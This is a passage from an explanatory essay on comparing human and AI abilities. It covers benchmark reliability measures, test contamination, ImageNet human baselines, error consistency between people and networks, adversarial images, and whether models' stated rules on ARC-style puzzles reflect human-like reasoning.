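ARC Prize gave each tester one attempt at a game, and its policy is to run each model once instead of averaging several runs. But Astra had one run at each of six effort levels, and the launch text of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the best of the six scores. TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort. Reporting the best score made little difference here because all six scores with the adapter were above 96%, but scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

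The number of tries matters more when a machine is unreliable. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, and each try is independent of the others:

- On one try, it succeeds 97% of the time.
- On at least one of four tries, it succeeds 1 − 0.03⁴ of the time, or more than 99.999%.
- On all four tries, it succeeds 0.97⁴ of the time, or about 89%.

The second measure suits problems where people can easily recognise a right answer, such as finding a proof that a computer can check. The third is better for routine work that nobody will check, such as reading thousands of invoices.

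Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) applied all three measures to simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change, for example, the names or the layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

The researchers used those six answers to estimate the scores for four tries. If a model got five of the six right, then 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers contain no mistake, so it scores 33% for getting all four right and 100% for getting at least one right. The strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 correct answers in a row.

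| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. That drop is large, but it would be much larger if their mistakes were independent. A model with a 97% chance of answering correctly each time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time.

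The models did better than that because their mistakes fell repeatedly on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are almost identical, so it got nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time, and asking again would hardly help. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, was much less consistent. It answered 74.8% of questions correctly on one try, 85.4% on at least one of four tries and 60.9% on all four. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

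Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks but mostly fail to use it consistently. Their evidence is that the models got at least one of 16 answers right in nearly every family. But a model can meet that condition by solving one of the four variants and always failing another. GPT-6.2 Astra apparently has a few fixed blind spots, which need a different remedy from inconsistency.

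Another AI model sorted the wrong answers by cause and classified 73% of them as mistakes in visual perception. Extra thinking helped little on vision questions. On the strictest measure, Gemini 4 Carbon's score in mathematics and following procedures rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, while its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

Four people tried each original question once, with only pen and paper or a plain notepad. Nobody tried the variants, so there is no human score on the strict measure. The human score on the 315 original questions that the researchers started with was 80.3%. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, along with others that were ambiguous or had faulty variants, and the human score on the remaining questions was 90.8%. A new group of people would probably score lower than that, because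 the researchers chose the questions partly by how well the first group did on them.

On a single try, the best models beat the people who defined the questions as easy. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering correctly on every attempt, and the attempts were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The real figure could be far higher, since someone who understands a question will probably get it right again, but the exam doesn't measure it. So although the models aren't perfectly reliable, the results don't show whether they are less reliable than people.

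A fair test would be hard to arrange. People remember questions they have just answered, while a model starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. Evaluators could space the human attempts weeks apart or use only new variants, but people would still learn from practice. The choice of questions also disadvantages the models, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of a panel of AI models had got wrong. Most of the 18 models came out later, so the questions were not chosen to defeat them in particular. Still, an exam made from questions that people often get wrong would produce very different results.

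### Questions the machine has seen before

A fair test of reasoning also requires that neither the people nor the model have seen the questions before. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can allow the model to answer from memory instead of reasoning, and it is difficult to rule out for models trained on much of the internet.

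One way to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's tasks is to look for knowledge that the test did not give it. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, it gave the model grids of numbers without naming the test or saying which colour each number stood for. Gemini's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the benchmark's colour code. This is strong evidence that the training data contained ARC tasks, but not that it contained the answers to the tasks in this test.

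Another method is to change the wording or details of a question and see whether the score falls, since a memorised answer is useless once the question has changed. In Humanity's First Exam, the 12 leading models' scores on the variants were within 4.5 percentage points of their scores on the originals. This suggests they hadn't memorised the originals, which the researchers had written from scratch.

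A third method is to compare scores on public and private questions. A model that does much better on the public ones may have trained on them, or those questions may just be easier. It isn't clear which ARC-AGI-3 set is easier. The foundation's April paper says the public games are easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy says the unpublished leaderboard games are. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard with the standard harness. This gap suggests contamination if the public games are harder, but it may only reflect the difference in difficulty if they are easier. Human scores on both sets would help show which is easier, but ARC Prize has published detailed human results only for the public games.

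High scores on public questions deserve particular caution. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using the public games. The harness may well be very good, but the ARC Prize Foundation had already released a program that gets 100% on those games just by replaying human moves.

Keeping the questions private prevents that kind of trick, but not every kind. To test a model that runs only on its owner's computers, an evaluator has to send the questions there. ARC Prize calls its 55 leaderboard games "semi-private" for this reason. It requires companies to agree not to keep the data, and plans to replace the benchmark about once a year. Another 55 games are more closely guarded and are used in a public competition whose entries must run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* reports a winning score of 72.56% in that competition. The leading commercial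 models can't take that test unless their owners hand over the models.

Keeping test questions secret also doesn't stop a company from training on imitations of them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can repeatedly invent tasks similar to the public examples, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, the private questions may closely resemble what the model has trained on, even though nobody has leaked them. The foundation believes this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. It therefore tried to make ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, and published only 25 of the 135 games.

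People have prior experience too. Many of the testers had presumably played video games, and all of them had spent years learning how objects move and collide. The foundation tried to reduce this advantage by avoiding resemblances to existing games, but it deliberately kept basic knowledge of objects and space, because people acquire it early and have it in common. Even if evaluators make sure that neither a person nor a language model has seen a particular question, they can't give the two the same prior experience.

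## Equal accuracy and different errors in image recognition

Two test-takers with the same score may have missed entirely different questions. Some of the best evidence on this comes from image recognition, where researchers have compared people and machines picture by picture. The field also produced one of the first well-known claims that a machine had exceeded human performance.

### The 5.1% that a machine beat

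*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, February 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a benchmark for identifying the contents of photographs. The best human error rate was 5.1%. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, including cowboy boots and breeds of dog, and an answer counted as right if the official label was among five guesses.

The human figure in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, choosing from a list that showed 13 example photographs for each category. Another annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of those mistakes happened because the annotator didn't notice that the right category was on the list. If 12.0% had become the human standard, the best entry in the 2013 ImageNet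 contest, with an error rate of 11.7%, would already have counted as superhuman.

The machine's lead was also only 0.16 points. The human error rate was measured on 1,500 images, which gives it a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, roughly seven times that lead. The machine's 4.94% came from combining the answers of six networks, and the best single network had an error rate of 5.71%. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, since machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday things.

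Five members of a research team prepared much more thoroughly for a later test, reported in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020). They practised on a set of 3,000 images, wrote a guide to 431 of the categories and consulted a dog-show judge. Then they labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from a newer test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had built the newer set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

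Shankar and colleagues also changed the scoring. About 18% of the ImageNet pictures had more than one correct label. A photograph labelled "desk", for example, might also show a laptop and a keyboard. The researchers accepted any correct label but allowed only one guess, because five guesses make some questions too easy. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can name all five.

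| | ImageNet | New images | ImageNet, objects only | New images, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

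On the ImageNet pictures, the best model beat two of the five people. On the new pictures, which were meant to be just like the ImageNet ones, its score fell by almost six points, putting it below all five people, whose overall scores changed by no more than a point. A claim of human-level accuracy that was reasonable on the first set would therefore have been wrong on the second.

Three of the five participants had seen the test images during earlier work, though they then avoided looking at them for six months. Persons D and E had not seen them, and they also beat the best model. All five were specialists in this benchmark by the end, so their scores are little evidence of how well an ordinary person would do with 1,000 categories, including over a hundred dog breeds.

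*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that two newer models had overtaken the best of the five people on the 1,000 ImageNet pictures, although that person was still slightly ahead on objects, at 99.0%.

People and models also had trouble with different images. In the 2020 test, all five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models in the study missed the same 27 images, only two of which were among the people's ten. Nineteen of the 27 showed objects, such as a cup and a nail.

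### How a network classifies an image

Most of the models in these tests were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify a picture in several steps:

1. The picture enters as numbers. A typical input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers.
2. The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. One filter might give a high total wherever there is a vertical edge, and another wherever there are fine stripes.
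3. The network sets negative totals to zero or shrinks them. At some stages it also keeps only the highest total in each small area, so that later filters cover more of the picture.
4. Further layers apply new filters to the results of the layer before, and so respond to combinations of edges, colours and patterns.
5. The last layers turn these results into a score for each category. The category with the highest score is the answer.

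The weights come from training on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Whenever the network does badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the score of the right category.

Nobody tells the network which features to use. It can label many pictures correctly without knowing an object's overall shape, since a small patch of fur or feathers is often enough to identify an animal. Many researchers had assumed that networks assembled edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects, such as cars. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested a network that examines patches only nine pixels square and can't learn how they fit together. Its five guesses included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

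### A cat with an elephant's skin

To find out whether shape or texture matters more, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which the two conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks classified the same 1,280 pictures. The whole study, including simpler tests with silhouettes and outlines, involved 97 people and 48,560 trials.

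When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people mostly identified them by shape and the four networks mostly by texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. All four networks had correctly classified the original photographs of the objects and the textures.

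The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer gave away the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. The network's design was the same, so the original preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. Top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 82.6%, but training on both kinds of picture and then on ordinary ones alone raised it to 93.3%, slightly above the original network's.

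The shape score depends partly on how much texture a picture contains. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that the score rises when researchers remove the texture from the background, even though the object's shape and the network stay the same. This doesn't explain the difference between people and networks, because both saw the same pictures, but it is a reason not to read 22% as the share of a network's knowledge that concerns shape.

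### Whether the errors coincide

If people and networks rely on different cues, they should fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring this with *error consistency*, which uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. Suppose that both are 90% accurate. By chance, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pictures and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. Out of 1,000 pictures, each observer misses 100, and κ depends on how many of those misses they share:

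| Shared misses | Pictures on which they agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 820 | 0 |
| 55 | 910 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 |

The correction for chance is important because two accurate observers will agree on most pictures, whichever ones each gets wrong. Here they would agree on 80% of the pictures even if they never missed the same one.

The formula can also be applied to the ImageNet results. The annotator behind the 5.1% figure and GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, were both right on 1,352 of the 1,500 pictures and both wrong on 30. They therefore agreed on 92.1%, against 88.8% expected by chance, which gives a κ of about 0.30. A second annotator labelled 204 of the same pictures, and the κ between the two people was only about 0.23. On this evidence, the main annotator's errors were no more like the second annotator's than like GoogLeNet's. But the comparison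 is very uncertain, because the two people shared only five errors, two of them on pictures with a wrong official label.

When a person and a model make different errors, combining their answers can lower the error rate. If somebody could always tell whether the annotator or GoogLeNet was right, the only errors left would be the 30 pictures that both missed, for an error rate of 2.0%.

Altered pictures produce more errors and so make a better test. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, Geirhos and colleagues found an average κ of 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. They also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain that predicted the activity of primate neurons unusually well. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so by this measure it behaved like another standard network.

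A κ near zero is good evidence that two observers work differently, but a high κ doesn't prove that they work in the same way, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list by different methods. κ also doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, the two still count as agreeing.

### Ninety people and 52 models

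*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred, rotated and noisy photographs. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials in a darkened room. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further visual processing. These limits were meant to make human viewing more like that of the networks, which mostly process a picture in a single pass.

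The 52 models included standard networks trained on ImageNet and newer ones trained on far more pictures. Five of them show that accuracy is only loosely connected to making human-like errors.

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
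| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | About 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 models and much more accurate than people overall. ResNet-50 was 27 points less accurate than Noisy Student, but its errors were more like people's. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, had the most human-like errors of any model, but people's errors were still considerably more like each other's than like CLIP's.

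The results depended on how the pictures were altered. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and those with conflicting shape and texture), people were more robust than the models, and more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other 12 sets, the best models were more accurate than people, but more accurate models didn't make more human-like errors. Human-level accuracy on noisy or rotated pictures is therefore poor evidence that a model sees them as people do.

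The networks' errors overlapped with one another's much more than with people's. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a network of a different design, had a κ of 0.74. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on the repainted ones, had a κ of only 0.44. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, cues that happen to predict the label. If so, it is harder to catch one network's mistakes by comparing its answers with those of another trained on the same pictures.

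The claim that models beat people applies only when people see the images briefly. The researchers acknowledge that people might have done better with more time. The best models' lead might then have shrunk or disappeared.

### Pictures made to fool a machine

*Adversarial images* are pictures designed to make a machine give a wrong answer. Some are meaningless patterns that a network classifies as a familiar object, such as coloured static that it labels an armadillo. Others are ordinary pictures with small changes. In one case, changing 2% of the pixels near the border made a network classify a daisy as a jaguar. These mistakes look so strange that many researchers took them as proof that networks see quite differently from us.

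Zhou and Firestone replied in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) that the comparison had been unfair. A network has to pick one of its labels, even for a picture of nothing, while people can say they see no object. The researchers therefore gave people similar choices. In their first experiment, 200 people looked at 48 meaningless patterns and guessed which of two labels a network had given each one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

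People might have managed this by matching colours alone, since an orange blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. In another experiment, people chose between the two labels the network ranked highest, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". They still tended to choose the top-ranked label for 71% of the patterns. When they could choose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance. The results were similar when the researchers asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

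Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed data from the earlier work and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and networks than previously reported, and it varied with the choice of pictures and the design of the experiment. For some well-known ways of making adversarial images, they found no agreement.

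Zhou and Firestone's reply works best for meaningless patterns, where the machine's answers seem strange partly because it has to choose a label. It works less well for altered pictures of real things. In one of their experiments, people could often guess which wrong answer a network had given for a handwritten digit, but only when asked to set aside the digit they saw themselves, so they were predicting the network's mistake rather than making it.

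Comparisons are also difficult because researchers usually search for pictures that fool the machine, and seldom for ones that fool people. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a case in which the choice of pictures seemed to matter a great deal. Researchers had cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. They found that a tiny further reduction lowered accuracy by an average of 71 percentage points for people but only 14 for machines, which looked like a deep difference. When another group used a machine to select the crops, a network showed a moderately large drop and people a small one. The procedures differed in other ways too, but the original result may have arisen because the researchers chose pictures at the limit of what people could recognise.

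### Models that see and read

The leading AI systems now handle pictures and text together, and training with language may make their vision more like ours. In a small experiment, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that such training made networks rely less on texture and more on shape. CLIP's relatively human-like errors fit this finding, but Geirhos and colleagues found that language alone didn't explain them, since a version of CLIP with a different design did poorly.

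These multimodal models are often better at questions that need expert knowledge than at basic visual perception. *BabyVision* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, but says that strong scores on such tests don't guarantee good basic perception. In an earlier study, a model scored 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the pictures. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven on ten kinds of elementary visual task and found that the models did much worse.

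Familiarity seems to help models recognise shapes more than it helps people. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), models recognised shapes much better when they belonged to a nameable object than when they were abstract. People recognised both kinds almost perfectly. The models apparently relied on knowing what kind of object they were looking at, which they couldn't do with abstract shapes.

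Some of these results are dated, and newer models do better on many simple tasks. But *HumanSightBench*, published in November 2026, still reports consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that ordinary people find easy, despite better overall scores. Visual perception also accounted for most of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues found in Humanity's First Exam.

Different models still tend to fail a given task for the same reason. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 intuitive visual tasks, such as judging whether something would fit in a space. Models misread what was visible in 53% of the failures and used faulty logic in only 5%. In most of the rest, they failed to infer something that wasn't directly visible. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of the failures on it had the same cause.

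Models also still make different errors from people. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that, on six tests of reading charts and graphs, every model's pattern of errors resembled the human pattern much less than people's patterns resembled one another. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) points to a possible reason. Recent models sometimes still seem to rely on different parts of a picture than people do, though they have largely overcome several problems that older models had in describing scenes.

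Several of the models that Kang and colleagues tested were more accurate than people but made different errors. The model whose errors best matched those of a group of people had a κ of about 0.4, meaning about 40% fewer disagreements than unrelated errors would produce. When one person's errors were compared with those of the rest of the group, κ was 0.63. Comparing the 0.4 with CLIP's 0.281 doesn't measure progress, because the tests used different pictures and a group's combined answers are steadier than one person's.

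## Whether right answers show human-like reasoning

When a person plays chess very well, we can reasonably infer that they are intelligent. They must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this inference fails for a machine that got its skill in another way. Programmers built Deep Blue to play chess, and much of the intelligence behind its moves came from them.

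People who claim that a machine reasons at human level often infer equal ability from equal scores. In image recognition, models that matched people's accuracy still made different errors. Puzzles allow a more direct check of reasoning, because researchers can ask both people and models to state the rule behind an answer.

### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between performance and competence in 1965. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" may still know the past tense of "swim". Someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

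Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines in both directions. A machine can succeed by a different route from people, so success doesn't establish a shared ability. It can also fail for a superficial reason despite having the ability. Psychologists face the same problem with infants, who may drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity. In a puppet show, infants stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do expect things to fall.

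Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison fairer:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can fool a network even though people can't see them. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to fool them became visible. A cat altered until the networks called it a dog also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
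- **Give people the machine's limits.** Zhou and Firestone did this when they made people choose from a network's own labels.
- **Fit the task to each.** Psychologists who study reward offer water to rats and money to adults, because offering money to both would not test the same thing.

A difference that survives such adjustments is more likely to be deep. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak. Firestone's example for machines is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance, although the shapes were simple and there were only two possible answers. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network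 still performed at chance after a million.

### Comparing machines with real people

Even a carefully designed test can mislead if researchers overestimate people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation". It leads critics to blame machines for faults that people share, or to assume people manage without help they actually receive.

Critics often complain that neural networks need far more data than people do. The Go program AlphaGo learned from 160,000 recorded games and then played more than 100 million against itself, while its human opponent, Lee Sedol, can't have played more than 50,000. But Buckner argues that we usually undercount human experience. An adult watching an infant play with a new toy for ten minutes may count that as one example. At ten to twelve distinguishable images a second, the infant has seen 6,000 to 7,200 views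 of the toy, and the brain replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner would count tens of thousands of examples.

This is a good reply to the claim that children learn from a single example, but it doesn't remove the gap in every case. Lee would have had to replay each game 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total. Views of one toy are also less varied than the same number of separate photographs.

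Buckner also distrusts claims that machines lack "real" or "genuine" learning, because critics can define those words more strictly whenever a machine passes a test. Some have reserved "real" learning for those who can justify what they know with formal definitions, as a mathematics student might, but that standard would exclude children learning to walk.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills across a range of tasks. The definition takes three things into account:

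- *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts, whether from evolution or from its programmers.
- *Experience* is the practice or data it receives.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is, roughly, how much the system has to adapt to situations that its experience didn't cover.

If two systems start with similar knowledge, the more intelligent one gains more skill from the same amount of practice, or needs less practice to reach the same skill.

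Developers can make a system skilled at a task by programming in the solution or by supplying unlimited training data. A high score after vast training is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, because the training may have left very little for the system to work out. The system might still be an efficient learner, but the score doesn't measure that. For a fair comparison between people and machines, Chollet wants a shared range of tasks, similar priors and a level of skill that both can reach. Researchers would then compare how much experience each needs to reach that level.

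Chollet doesn't present this definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

Chollet designed the first ARC benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, to put the definition into practice. It has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them originally private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair showing the result of changing the other. The solver must work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and build the result cell by cell. The puzzles assume only basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. Chollet also chose puzzles that he thought would be hard to mass-produce, so that nobody could get a high score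 by using extra practice puzzles.

The benchmark remained hard for AI programs for about five years. The best program in a 2024 contest solved about 54% of a private set of puzzles. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of a different set, or 88% with more computing. People averaged 64% on somewhat easier public puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that o3 produced about 170 times as much text to get the higher score. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the benchmark, but only 54.2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The survey describes this as part of a consistent 2.5- to 3-fold drop between the two benchmarks, but those two scores differ by a factor of only 1.7.

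ARC-AGI-1 no longer controls for experience as Chollet intended, because models have very probably trained on its puzzles or imitations of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the result "knowledge overfitting". It also says reasoning models have made real progress, because they can adapt to somewhat unfamiliar tasks if their training covered the broader subject.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

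A correct grid doesn't show how the solver found it. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, therefore asked models for the rule too. They tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The models received the puzzles either as pictures or as text with a number for each colour.

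Machines had improved quickly on these puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported scores of 25% for GPT-4 and 91% for people. In the new study, o3 was more accurate than people. It scored 77.1% on the text version at medium effort, while people, who saw pictures, scored 73% when only their first attempts counted.

The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand. A rule could express the intended idea, fit the examples in an unintended way, or be wrong. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, and both a human participant and Claude stated this rule. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. Its rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle.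 Claude looked for the numbers that appeared least often and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

The table shows the results at medium effort, with the models able to run Python code.

| Model | Correct answers, text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct answers, pictures | Intended rule stated, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
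| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Most of the models' correct text answers came with the intended rule, but a sizeable minority didn't. For people, only about 7% of correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify the rules people gave for another 19% of correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. People also never saw the colour numbers, so they couldn't have used them as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use them if they could.

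A stated rule may also be an explanation made up afterwards. People do this too. In experiments Buckner describes, researchers secretly swapped the item a person had chosen, and most people then justified a choice they hadn't made. In the ConceptARC study, more than 90% of the answers the researchers checked matched the rule stated with them. The rules are therefore a reasonable guide to how the model worked, though not a record of it.

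When the puzzles were shown as pictures, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. All three stated the rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Gemini stated it in nearly a quarter of the puzzles but produced the correct grid in only 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3's score rose from 5.6% to 29.2% when it could run code, which it used to analyse the image.

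### Pattern matching or reasoning

Some people conclude from such results that models retrieve patterns from their training and recombine them, without understanding the rule. Shortcuts based on colour numbers fit this view, as does the models' dependence on familiar material. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that even reasoning models need extensive knowledge of a subject before they can adapt to new tasks in it.

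Tests that check the same rule in several ways further support this view. Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and five further tests on each. These tests required the model to write a program for the rule, judge whether other pairs of grids followed it, make up a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%.

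Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with an 85% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. Much of the rest may be ordinary unreliability. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tests, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each test once, and in 20.2% when given a single test five times. The models sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then gave an answer that broke it. But each test ran in a fresh session, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have settled on a different one. Nobody gave people the five tests, so Buckner's warning applies here too.

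Others think models do reason, but differently from people. Gemini's rule about sizes and colour numbers was a valid inference from the examples it had. It was a poor choice only because people had assigned the numbers to colours arbitrarily, and nobody had told Gemini that.

Models' internal states also provide some evidence. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles and recorded the internal state of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, after it read each puzzle's examples. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar states, even when their rules and layouts differed. Where the effect was strongest, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still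 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore seems to represent something more abstract than the appearance of the grids, but the researchers haven't shown that it uses this information to find its answers.

For some purposes the dispute doesn't matter. Chollet accepts performance as a good measure when the only goal is to do the specified task. A company that needs invoices read correctly has no reason to care whether the software reads them as a clerk would. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* takes the same view but recommends tasks in varied formats, because quirks of one format can raise or lower a score. Even Beger and colleagues think non-human reasoning can be useful, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences. They want models to share human abstractions mainly so that people can understand the models' explanations and rely on the models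 in new situations.

How a system reaches its answers matters more when nobody can test it on every case it will have to handle. A rule based on the numbers used to represent colours stops working if someone changes those numbers, and a user who has seen only correct answers has no warning that this will happen.

### New proofs and simple mistakes

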